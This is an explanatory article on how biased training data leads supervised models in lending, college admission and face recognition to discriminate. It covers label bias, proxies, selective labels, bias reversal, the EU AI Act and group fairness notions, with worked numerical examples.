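# Fairness in supervised learning for lending, college admission and face recognition: how bias in training data becomes discrimination

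## The three prediction tasks and the data they learn from

Research on fairness in supervised learning studies how models trained on past examples come to treat some groups worse than others, and how to measure and reduce the difference. Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers a general rule from cases whose answers are already known. Lenders use it to predict who will repay, colleges use it to sort applicants, and police forces use it to match a face to a photograph. In *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023) mention all three uses and warn that such models may inherit biases from their training data. This concern predates current technology. In the 1980s St George's, a London medical school, screened applicants with a program that was modelled on its staff's past decisions and reproduced their prejudice.

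The three tasks learn from very different records, and much of what can go wrong in each depends on who made the records and why.

### How a model learns from examples

The training data are a list of past cases. Each case has features, which are the model's inputs (such as an applicant's income), and a label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict (such as "repaid"). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the features into a score. When the label has only two possible values, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", the score estimates the probability that the label is positive for a person with those features.

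Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a score is. A common choice for two-valued labels is cross-entropy. If the model gives a borrower probability *p* of repaying, the loss is −ln *p* when the borrower repays and −ln(1 − *p*) when the borrower defaults. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the borrower repays and about 2.30 if not, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over all the examples is as small as the procedure can make it.

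Two features of this recipe matter for fairness. First, the loss only compares scores with labels, so a model that closely reproduces prejudiced labels gets as low a loss as one that closely reproduces accurate labels. Second, the loss is averaged over all examples, so a small group has little effect on it. If one group supplies 5% of the examples and the loss is at first the same for all groups, doubling that group's loss raises the average by only 5%. Khalili and colleagues note more generally that a model trained only to minimise total loss may be biased against certain groups.

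To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a case is approved or two faces are declared a match. Research papers often use 0.5, but a lender would normally base the threshold on costs. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4. If *p* is the probability of repayment, approving the loan makes money on average only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 4, or *p* is above 0.8. A lender can change the threshold, and therefore who gets a loan, without retraining the model. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) accordingly treats the choice of threshold as a separate step after training.

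### What lending, admission and face recognition learn from

A lending model learns from the repayment records of past borrowers. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists the usual inputs as credit history, the size and purpose of the loan, employment, income, housing status and address, as well as sex, age and marital status. The label records whether the borrower repaid, so the lender observes it only for people it chose to lend to. Nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

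The features can also misstate or omit parts of a person's history. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banking institutions. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal lending, so these measures understate how reliably their members have repaid. US credit reports also omit some information deliberately, dropping a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. These limits mostly reflect a view about how long a failure should count against someone, rather than a concern for accuracy.

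In college admission, the developer can train a model on either an admissions committee's past decisions or students' later performance, usually their grades. A model trained on past decisions predicts what the committee would have decided about a new applicant, not how well the applicant would do. Grades seem closer to what a college wants to know, but they exist only for students the college admitted who then enrolled, so the selective labels problem occurs here too. Grades are also a narrow target. Mitchell and colleagues use admission as an example of reducing the larger goals of higher education to a single number because that number is available.

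Admission models use the institutions an applicant attended, grades, test scores, extracurricular activities and sometimes an interview score. Makhlouf and colleagues name GRADE, a system for graduate admissions, among those that colleges have used. They note that people still make the final decision, while the software typically serves as a first filter to remove clear rejections. Human review is therefore only a partial safeguard, because a person may never read an application that the filter wrongly removes.

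Face recognition learns from photographs labelled only with the identity of the person shown. A typical training set holds several pictures of each of many thousands of people. The model learns to turn any photograph into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. In use, the system scores the similarity of two photographs, mostly of people who were not in the training set, and counts them as a match if the score is above the threshold.

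Face verification makes a single comparison, for instance between a traveller and their passport photograph. Face identification compares one photograph with a whole database to find out who somebody is. Either can miss a true match or declare a false one. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system declares a match. In a police search, a false match can put the wrong person under suspicion.

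Identity labels in face recognition rarely reflect prejudice. Some are wrong, because the collections that researchers assemble from the web contain misnamed pictures, but labelling two photographs as the same woman involves no judgement about what she deserves, whereas an admission label may itself be such a judgement. Bias in face recognition must therefore enter mainly by other routes, such as the choice of people in the training photographs, the quality of the pictures, or a threshold that developers tuned on one population and customers apply to another. Suresh and Guttag similarly trace problems in image recognition generally to training and test sets that do not represent everyone equally. Their example is ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was worse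 at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan than in Western ones. Because ImageNet is a collection for recognising objects and scenes, this is evidence about the mechanism but not about the size of the effect for faces.

### Three meanings of "bias in data"

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists more than fifteen kinds of bias. Three of them matter most for lending, admission and face recognition, and it is useful to distinguish them because they need different remedies.

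The data can misrepresent people, as when a committee has rejected capable applicants because of their race, or a credit file omits loans that a family repaid in full. Errors in the labels that systematically disfavor one group are called label bias.

The data can also be an unrepresentative sample, even if every entry is true. For example, a lender may train a model on approved borrowers and then use it to score all applicants, who are a different mix of people. Even when a sample mirrors the population exactly, a group may still be under-represented, meaning the sample has too few examples of the group for the model to fit it well. Suresh and Guttag observe that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a faithful sample will contain few of its members and the model will probably be less reliable for them.

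Finally, the data can accurately record unequal circumstances. Suppose members of one group default more often because they earn less and have smaller savings, partly as a result of past discrimination. The data can show this without errors or missing people. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias and distinguish it from statistical bias, which they define as a mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is. More careful measurement does not remove societal bias. Whether a lender should act on such data is a question about values, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it may have no technical solution.

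Suresh and Guttag illustrate the practical difference with an invented example. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces because it had too little data on women, and collecting more photographs of them reduces the problem. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that scores women low when predicting the suitability of job candidates. It doesn't help, because the model was trained on human assessors' ratings that are wrong, and further ratings from the same source carry the same error.

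A raw gap between groups is not enough to tell which kind of bias is present, or whether there is any. Mehrabi and colleagues describe the best-known case, graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley. Overall, the university admitted a smaller fraction of women than of men, but within departments women did as well as men and in some cases slightly better. The overall gap arose because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Someone who trained a model on those decisions and looked only at the totals would have wrongly concluded from the labels that departments favored men.

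### Measuring decisions for two groups

We can use a made-up lender to define a few standard rates for comparing groups. The lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. We assume for now that we know whether each applicant would repay, even if the lender rejects them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved | 760 | 550 |
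| Approved, and repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, and default | 40 | 100 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 80 | 50 |
| Rejected, and would have defaulted | 160 | 400 |
| **Base rate** | 80% | 50% |
| **Approval rate** | 76% | 55% |
| **True positive rate** | 90% | 90% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Precision** | 94.7% | 81.8% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is positive, here the share who would repay. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, which is 720 of 800 in group A and 450 of 500 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, which is 40 of 200 in group A and 100 of 500 in group B. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 720 of 760 in group A and 450 of 550 in group B.

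In both groups, the lender approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Yet group A gets far more loans, and an approved applicant from group B is over three times as likely to default (18.2% against 5.3%). These differences come entirely from the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of applicants in each group who would repay.

In practice a lender could not complete this table. It knows how many people it approved and how many of those repaid, so it can calculate the approval rate and precision. The other three rates depend on what the rejected applicants would have done, which nobody knows because of selective labels. Estimating the true positive rate of real loan decisions therefore requires either making an assumption about rejected applicants or lending to a few of them and seeing whether they repay.

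### Discrimination in law, and the EU AI Act

A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. In regulated fields such as credit, employment and housing, statutes list the traits. Most technical work compares two groups along one trait, which can miss discrimination against people who belong to two protected groups. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women. The women could not prove sex discrimination because white women did not suffer it, and they could not prove race discrimination because Black men did not.

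US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision is based on a protected trait, such as when a lender requires a higher score from applicants because they are in group B. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender that applied the same income requirement to everyone but approved 76% of one group and 55% of another would not have treated anyone differently because of their group, but it might have to show that the requirement serves a legitimate need. A 2026 federal rule addresses the extent to which US lenders are still liable for disparate impact. A blind model, which does not receive group membership as a feature, avoids the most obvious kind of disparate treatment, but it can still produce very unequal results through a permitted feature such as address.

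*Annex III* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists AI systems that are high-risk because of how they are used. The list includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, determine admission to education at any level, or identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. It excludes fraud detection and one-to-one identity verification. Discrimination is one of the stated reasons for the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) warn that technical inaccuracies in remote identification may produce biased results, and that badly designed AI systems in education may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

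Under the draft, a tool that only prepares admission files for human assessment may fall outside the high-risk class, unless it profiles applicants. A system used only to set the price of credit also falls outside it, although Makhlouf and colleagues say a loan system can be unfair by setting an exorbitant interest rate as well as by refusing a loan. The Act prohibits live face recognition by police in public places, with a few exceptions such as searches for missing persons or for suspects in listed serious crimes.

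That prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems, which include checking for and correcting bias, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all three uses, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A type of system lawfully on the market before then may stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. The regulation also lets more companies and public bodies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a lender cannot even calculate its approval rates by ethnic group.

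## Theory: how bias in records, samples and past decisions reaches a model

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article, gives an early list of the ways biased data can lead an employer's hiring software to discriminate without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, contains a shorter version. An employer has to turn "good employee" into something measurable, and may pick a measure that puts one group at a disadvantage. The past examples the software learns from may reflect old prejudice or leave people out. The features may be too coarse to tell the members of one group apart. And the features that best predict performance may also reveal who belongs to which group.

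Computer scientists then made longer lists. Suresh and Guttag listed six sources of harm in their 2019 draft and seven in the final 2021 version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, arranged by the stage of development at which each arises. Mehrabi and colleagues arranged types of bias in a loop, in which data shape a model, the model shapes what people do, and their behaviour becomes new data. Such lists help developers name a problem, but estimating its size, and sometimes even identifying which group it hurts, requires some algebra.

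### What a trained model's score estimates

Take all the training cases that share the same features *x*, and suppose a fraction *q* of them have a positive label. If the model gives these cases the score *p*, its average cross-entropy loss on them is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = *q*, and squared error has its minimum at the same point. A flexible model with plenty of data therefore ends up close to

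*s*(*x*) = P(recorded label is positive | features *x*, case is in the training data).

A lender wants a slightly different quantity, the probability that an applicant with features *x* will actually repay. The two quantities differ if the records are wrong or if the people in the training data differ from the people who apply. Even when they agree, *x* may leave out something that matters, and a very simple model may approximate *s*(*x*) poorly. Every way that biased data leads to unequal treatment starts with one of these problems.

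### Biased labels

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants in each group would repay, but that the records wrongly show a quarter of group B's good outcomes as bad. If ν is the share of good outcomes that the records get wrong, then

recorded rate = (1 − ν) × true rate,

which gives 60% for group A and 0.75 × 60% = 45% for group B. Suppose also that the model's only feature is a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about group membership. Let it be a postcode, with all of A living in one and all of B in another. The model scores everyone in A at 60% and everyone in B at 45%. With a threshold of 50%, the lender approves all of A and none of B. An error of 15 percentage points in the records has become a gap of 100 points in approvals between two equally reliable groups. At a threshold of 40%, the same model would approve everybody and the error would do no harm.

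Ordinary testing would not expose this, because developers usually test a model on held-back cases from the same records. Judged against those records, the model is right for 57.5% of applicants, and approving everybody would be right for only 52.5%. The true figures are 50% for the model and 60% for approving everybody, so developers who relied on the test would choose the worse policy.

Real models use many features, so applicants within a group get different scores. If the records understate every B applicant's probability of repaying in the same proportion, an applicant whose true probability is *r* scores 0.75*r* and clears a threshold *t* only if *r* is above *t*/0.75. A threshold of 50% therefore requires a true probability above 67%. At a threshold of 80%, as in the earlier example of a lender weighing profits against losses, nobody in B can qualify, because the highest possible score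 is 75%.

*How to be fair?* (2024) proves a more general version, that under label bias the recorded rate is a linear function of the true rate for people with the same features in the same group. If the records are right more often than wrong, the line slopes upwards, so applicants within B are still ranked correctly and the harm comes from comparing them with applicants in A or with a common threshold. This assumes, as the paper states, that the bias depends mainly on group membership. If assessors marked down only Black applicants from certain schools, the ranking within the group would be wrong as well.

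College admission is the most exposed of the three tasks to biased labels, because its labels are often a committee's past judgements. To reduce this bias, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose restricting a model to features that experts have defined as relevant to merit. In lending, a repayment record is harder to falsify, but some banks' labels are a loan officer's verdict that an applicant is "qualified". *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) cites an experiment by Brock and De Haas in which more than 300 Turkish loan officers judged applications and showed bias against women whose profiles were identical to men's. Face recognition is largely free of this problem because its labels record people's identities.

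### Proxies, and why deleting the group column is not enough

The lender in the postcode example never gave its model a group column, so there was nothing to delete. Real proxies are less exact than that one, but they don't need to be exact. The score of a blind model is a weighted average of what it would have learned about each group separately:

*s*(*x*) = P(A | *x*) *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) + P(B | *x*) *s*<sub>B</sub>(*x*).

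Suppose group B makes up 90% of applicants in one postcode and 10% in another of equal size. With the biased records above, the two postcodes score 46.5% and 58.5%. At a threshold of 50%, the lender approves only applicants from the second postcode, who include 90% of group A and 10% of group B. It rejects everyone in any postcode where more than two-thirds of applicants belong to group B, including the group A applicants who live there.

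*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2023) describes how a clerk's prejudice can affect interest rates. A fair clerk sets the rate at β₀ − *x*₁, where β₀ is a base rate and *x*₁ depends on salary. A prejudiced clerk who knows the applicant's race adds a term *z*, positive for non-White applicants and negative for White ones. If applications arrive online and the prejudiced clerk cannot see race, the clerk can instead add a term *x*₂ for the postcode or first name. In a similar practice known as redlining, US banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods where mostly minorities lived.

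A regression makes the clerk's substitution automatically. Let *z* be +1 for non-White applicants and −1 for White ones, in equal numbers. Let *x*₂ be +1 or −1 by postcode and match *z* for 90% of people, and let salary be unrelated to both. If a developer deletes *z* and trains a model on the prejudiced clerk's rates, the coefficient on *x*₂ becomes the covariance of *z* and *x*₂ divided by the variance of *x*₂, which is 0.8. The average gap between the groups falls from 2 points to 1.28, so deleting *z* removes about a third of the discrimination. White residents of the mostly non-White postcode now also pay a surcharge.

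Grabowicz and colleagues propose keeping *z* during training and removing its effect afterwards. The model first learns β₀ − *x*₁ + *z*, so the prejudice is reflected in the *z* term and not in the weight on the postcode. The developer then averages the prediction over the possible values of *z*, which cancels the term and returns the fair clerk's rate. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of method minimises error on fair data when the discrimination is simply added, as it is here. The proof doesn't cover prejudice that multiplies or interacts with other features, as it did in the misrecorded repayments, and the method requires data on race.

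A proxy can also carry a real difference between groups instead of an error in the labels, and then the model is accurate. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that predicted how soon employees would quit. Distance between home and work was among its best predictors. Evolv left it out, knowing that it could be closely tied to race in segregated cities, but other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst regard such models as a problem because they are "too good", and see no obvious point at which a relevant feature becomes too closely correlated with group membership to use. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, finds a paradox in the law, which requires decision-makers to ignore the protected trait to avoid disparate treatment but to consider it to avoid disparate impact.

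Lending and admission data contain many proxies for group membership. Barocas and Selbst mention degrees from women's colleges and historically Black colleges, which a model would learn to mark down if past assessors had rejected the people who held them. Face recognition data usually has no group column, but skin colour, sex and approximate age are visible in the photographs.

### Too few examples of one group

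Labels can be correct and a group can still fare badly because it supplies little of the data. Imagine a model with one adjustable number *w*, whose ideal value is 10 for group A and 20 for group B. The losses are (*w* − 10)² for A and (*w* − 20)² for B. If 90% of the data come from A, training minimises

0.9(*w* − 10)² + 0.1(*w* − 20)²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. Group A has a loss of 1 and group B a loss of 81.

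Ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave *w* at 11. Using equal amounts of data from the two groups, or counting every B example nine times, would move *w* to 15 and give each group a loss of 25. But a company with nine-tenths of its customers in A would see its average loss rise from 9 to 25, and may decide against the change. In this example, it would be better to give the model a separate *w* for each group, which would bring both losses to zero. The conflict arises only because the groups need different values of *w* and the model has just one.

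Modern face recognition networks have millions of weights, which reduces the conflict, but a group with few examples still has a disadvantage because estimates from small samples are less precise. The typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so an average estimated from 100 people is about three times as far off as one estimated from 900. More data does help with this problem. Suresh and Guttag also cite evidence that some engineering choices make the disadvantage worse. Compressing a network tends to reduce its accuracy on rare kinds of example, as does a form of training that limits how much the model can reveal about any individual in the data.

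Barocas and Selbst thought the danger was greatest when the traits that predict success differ between groups. If a firm's few excellent older employees have different credentials from its many excellent younger ones, a model will learn to favor the younger employees' credentials. Under-representation may also occur with biased labels, since an institution that misjudges a group is likely to have few records of its members. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) builds on Blum and Stangl's model of data with both problems, in which the training set omits some members of the disadvantaged group and mislabels some of the qualified members who remain.

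Face recognition is the standard example of sampling bias, because its images come mostly from the web, where some populations are scarce. Mehrabi and colleagues report that light-skinned people make up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two well-known collections of faces. Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women account for only 4.4% and 7.4%, and that researchers used these collections to test systems. A test set with the same gaps as the training set hides the problem. If a system failed on 30% of pictures of a group that made up 4.4% of the test set, and on 1% of all the others, it would still score 97.7% overall. A lender with few borrowers from an immigrant community and a college with few past applicants from a particular country face the same difficulty.

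### Noisier features for one group

Sometimes a group has enough examples, but the features describe its members less precisely. Suppose that ability is normally distributed in both groups with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that an admission test measures it with random error. The best prediction of an applicant's ability is

50 + *k* × (test score − 50), where *k* = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of the error).

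The noisier the test, the smaller *k* is and the more the prediction shrinks towards the group's average. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B, *k* is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. Two applicants who both score 70 get predictions of 66 and 60. With a threshold of 62, the college admits the applicant from A and rejects the one from B. It admits about 9% of group A and 4.5% of group B, though 11.5% of each group has an ability above 62.

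Economists call this statistical discrimination, an idea that *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) traces to Phelps and Arrow in the early 1970s. It requires no prejudice, and which group it favors depends on the threshold. If the college set its threshold at 38, below the average, it would admit 95.5% of group B and 91% of group A, because shrinkage also raises the estimates for weak applicants.

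These figures assume that the model has each applicant's group as an input or can infer it. A linear model without this information, trained on equal numbers from each group, has to use one value of *k* for everyone, about 0.62. At the threshold of 62, it would admit around 4% of group A and 8% of group B, because group B's noisier scores are more often extreme. Group B gains places, but its admitted students are on average weaker than the model predicted. Whether noise reduces a group's places therefore depends on whether the model has information about group membership.

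Suresh and Guttag state in their draft that purely random measurement error cancels out once there is enough data. This is true of random errors in a numerical label, which average to zero, but not of errors in a feature. In the test-score calculation, the shrinkage remains even though the model already has unlimited data. A second test or better features would help.

Barocas and Selbst call this the problem of granularity. Employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may be a poor measure of skill, and members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities less often. More detailed information would identify the capable applicants among them, but it costs money, and an employer may find it cheaper to pass them over. The same problem arises in admission, and in lending when an applicant has a short or sparse record of past borrowing (a thin credit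 file). In face recognition, the equivalent is a poor photograph. If a camera records less detail in some people's faces, two pictures of the same person will look less alike, and the system will miss more true matches.

### One rule for two groups, with accurate data

A blind model can treat groups unequally even if the labels are correct, the sample is large and representative, and the features contain no errors. All it takes is that the same features mean different things in different groups. Suppose applicants with a certain income and credit history have a 10% risk of default in group A and 20% in group B, perhaps because families in B have less wealth to fall back on. If 80% of the applicants with these features belong to A, the model predicts

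0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

for everyone. The lender overstates A's risk by 2 points and understates B's by 8. If it charges interest according to risk, A's borrowers pay for part of B's defaults. If it refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 11%, it refuses A's applicants although their true risk is 10%.

Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias and say that the resulting model may suit no group, or only the dominant one. Unlike in the example with a single *w*, more data or weights would not help here, because the model lacks the one piece of information that separates the two risks. Its absence happens to favour B's borrowers in this case, if a loan at a low rate benefits someone with a one in five chance of defaulting.

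Hiding group membership from a model can also hurt the group that already suffers discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of high school teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students whose letters rate 7 out of 10 go on to average college grades of 3.0 in group A and 3.4 in group B, because teachers were too harsh on B's students. If 80% of the students with such letters belong to A, a model without group membership predicts 3.08 for all of them, which is 0.32 too low for B. A model given group membership can learn that B's students do better than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that giving an algorithm access to race is in some cases the best way to reduce the effect of biased data.

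Their conclusion depends on where the bias is. The biased letters are a feature, and the label, college grades, shows that they were wrong. If the label itself is biased, as with the misrecorded repayments, giving the model the group column only helps it reproduce the bias more exactly. A rule that always forbids or always permits the use of race will therefore do good in some cases and harm in others.

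This route exists in lending and admission wherever circumstances differ between groups, and face recognition has a similar one. A vendor normally sets one threshold for everybody. If the system tends to give higher similarity scores to pictures of two different people in one group than in another, the same score is weaker evidence of a match in that group, and the group's false match rate is higher.

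### Selective labels, and the saying "bias in, bias out"

Past decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem known as selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit repayment, student placement, hiring, medical testing and policing among the fields where researchers have encountered it. Using an economic model, Rambachan and Roth (2019) found in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that such data can produce the opposite of "bias in, bias out", the common saying that a model trained on prejudiced decisions will be prejudiced itself.

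Their argument is easiest to follow with a loan officer. The officer has the recorded features *x* and also an impression of the applicant that never enters the file, and forms an accurate estimate of the chance of repayment from both. The officer approves applicants from A if the estimate is at least *c*, but demands *c* + τ from applicants in B, where τ measures the prejudice. Let μ be the average chance of repayment for B applicants with features *x*, and *d* the amount by which the officer's impression raises or lowers it for a particular person. Among the approved B applicants, the average is

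μ + E[*d* | *d* ≥ *c* + τ − μ].

A larger τ excludes more of the weaker applicants, so the average among those who remain rises or stays the same. A model trained on the repayment of approved borrowers therefore scores B higher the more prejudiced the officer was, while A's score does not change. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

Suppose all applicants have the same file, and a third of each group make a strong impression and repay 90% of the time, a third make a middling one and repay 70% of the time, and a third make a weak one and repay 40% of the time. Both groups would repay 67% of the time on average. The officer approves A applicants with a chance of at least 60% and B applicants with a chance of at least 80%. What the model concludes then depends on what the developer asks it to predict:

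| What the model learns to predict | Training cases | Score for A | Score for B | Effect of the officer's prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower repaid | Approved applicants only | 80% | 90% | Reversed |
| Whether the officer approved | All applicants | 67% | 33% | Inherited |
| Whether the officer approved and the borrower repaid | All applicants | 53% | 30% | Inherited |

The last row describes a developer who fills in the missing outcomes by counting every rejected applicant as a failure. Rambachan and Roth prove that in both of the lower rows, more prejudice either makes scores less favourable to B or leaves them unchanged. This is because prejudice affects the label in those rows. In the top row, the label is accurate and prejudice affects only who is in the training data.

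Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million police stops and more than 350,000 searches. In this setting, a prejudiced officer searches more people from a group, so the unfavourable outcome produces the label. The officers' stated reasons for a stop stood in for the unrecorded impression. Rambachan and Roth deleted searches from the data to imitate officers with more or less bias against African Americans, and retrained a model each time. As the bias grew, the model trained to predict whether a search found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the two alternatives placed more there. The simulation confirms that the result holds with ordinary regression and finite data when officers follow the rule that the theory assumes, but it cannot show how often real decision-makers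 follow that rule.

Reversal happens only if the outcome is recorded accurately and the decision-maker knows something that the file omits. If the officer relied only on *x*, approved B applicants with a given file would repay exactly as often as others with that file, and prejudice would neither raise nor lower their score. Lenders that decide by software from recorded features come close to this case. The officer's prejudice must also take the form of demanding more from one group. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or a poorer ability to judge one group, might lead to different results.

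If the other features reveal the group completely, reversal still occurs in a blind model, which is trained without the group column. Proxies then benefit the group that suffered discrimination. If the other features reveal the group only partly, the gap between the groups may widen or narrow.

Reversal also works against groups that a decision-maker has favoured. If a college held applicants from one group to a lower bar, the committee selected them less strictly on the qualities that only it could judge, so a model trained on grades will score later applicants from that group lower. A more favourable score can also be inaccurate. In the example, the model gives group B a score of 90%, but only 67% of them would repay.

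Jin compared how much a firm would earn from two kinds of model when screening applicants from the disadvantaged group. One predicts outcomes among the people accepted in the past, and the other predicts the past decision. The first earns more up to a certain level of past prejudice, above which the second earns more. A plausible reason is that a very prejudiced predecessor accepted only a few exceptional people, so a model trained on their outcomes overestimates everyone else in the group. If so, competition will not reliably push firms away from models that copy prejudice, and the pressure is weakest where past prejudice was worst.

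In admission, the direction of the bias depends largely on the label. A model trained to predict the committee's decisions inherits its prejudice, while one trained to predict admitted students' grades may reverse it. Lenders mostly predict repayment among approved borrowers, so their models may also reverse past prejudice if human officers made the earlier decisions using private impressions. This problem is mostly absent from face recognition, because nobody has to approve a person before the identity in a photograph is known.

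### Feedback into the next training set

A model's decisions determine which outcomes the next model learns from. Suppose the lender replaces its officer with the repayment model from the top row of the table and approves anyone who scores at least 60%. Everyone in both groups now gets a loan. Because the officer's impressions no longer affect who is approved, 67% of borrowers in each group repay. A model trained on those loans scores both groups at 67%, so Group B's undeserved advantage disappears after one round.

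Underestimates of a group's repayment rate last much longer than overestimates, which a lender discovers from its losses. The lender with the misrecorded repayments scored group B at 45% and approved none of its members. Without new loans to B, there are no new repayments to record, so the next model learns only from the old records and the lender keeps refusing a group in which 60% would have repaid.

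A related loop arises when an institution watches one group more closely. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers at several sites. Managers check one site more often, record more errors there, and treat those errors as a reason to check it still more. Police use of face recognition could produce a similar loop. If a department searches a database of arrest photographs, each arrest adds a face that later searches could falsely match.

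Selective labels also make disparities hard to detect. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender can find no disparity among the people it approved while a large one exists among all applicants. The clearest case is the true positive rate, which is 100% among approved people in every group, whatever the lender does.

An obvious remedy is to predict the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and include them in the calculation. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the error that this introduces. For the gap in base rates between two groups,

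estimated gap = true gap + (*r*<sub>B</sub> ε<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub> ε<sub>A</sub>),

where *r* is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average amount by which the predictions for those rejected people are too high. Suppose 60% of A and 50% of B would repay, the lender rejects half of B, and its predictions for them are 20 points too high, while those for A are correct. The error is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, and the gap disappears from the lender's statistics.

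The lender can estimate ε only by learning about people it would normally refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kilbertus and others showing that a decision-maker has to approve some applicants partly at random to avoid making the bias worse. Their own algorithm encourages such exploration. In simulations based partly on real data, it came close to the fairness and reward of a decision-maker who could see every applicant's true outcome. A bank that explores this way makes some loans it expects to lose money on, and the borrowers who default end up with damaged credit records.

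## Fairness between groups: equal approvals, equal errors, calibration and equal loss

A group notion of fairness requires some average to be the same in every protected group. The notions disagree about which average matters. To write them as formulas, let *G* be a person's group, *Y* the true outcome (1 if the person would repay), *Ŷ* the decision (1 if the lender approves) and *S* the model's score. The made-up lender from the first section, with 1,000 applicants in each group, passes some of these tests and fails others:

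| Notion | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approvals among all applicants | 76% | 55% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approvals among people who would repay | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Approvals among people who would repay, and among those who would default | 90% and 20% | 90% and 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Repayment among approved applicants | 94.7% | 81.8% | No |
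| Equal misclassification | Wrong decisions among all applicants | 12% | 15% | No |

To illustrate the tests that concern scores, suppose a second lender gives every applicant a score of either 90% or 40%. In both groups, exactly 90% of applicants with the higher score repay, and exactly 40% of those with the lower score do. In group A, 800 applicants score 90% and 200 score 40%. In group B, 200 score 90% and 800 score 40%, so the base rates are again 80% and 50%. This two-score lender approves only the applicants who score 90%.

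### Blindness

A decision rule *d* is blind if *d*(*x*) = *d*(*x*′) whenever the features *x* and *x*′ of two applicants differ only in protected traits. The moral idea is that group membership should not count for or against anyone. The definition places no condition on outcomes, so a blind model trained on biased labels can still reproduce their bias through proxies for the protected traits.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that ignoring group membership can harm a protected group even when the data are accurate. Their example is COMPAS, a score that ignores sex and that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with the same score. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would detain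 some women who posed less risk than men who went free. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men, and the state's Supreme Court accepted this because it makes the scores more accurate.

Accuracy isn't the only concern, and there are legal arguments for blindness to group membership. US constitutional law treats government decisions based on race or sex as suspect from the outset, and a lender that scored the sexes differently would risk a claim of disparate treatment. These are reasons to keep group membership out of individual decisions, but developers still need it in training and testing to find out whether a model treats groups differently.

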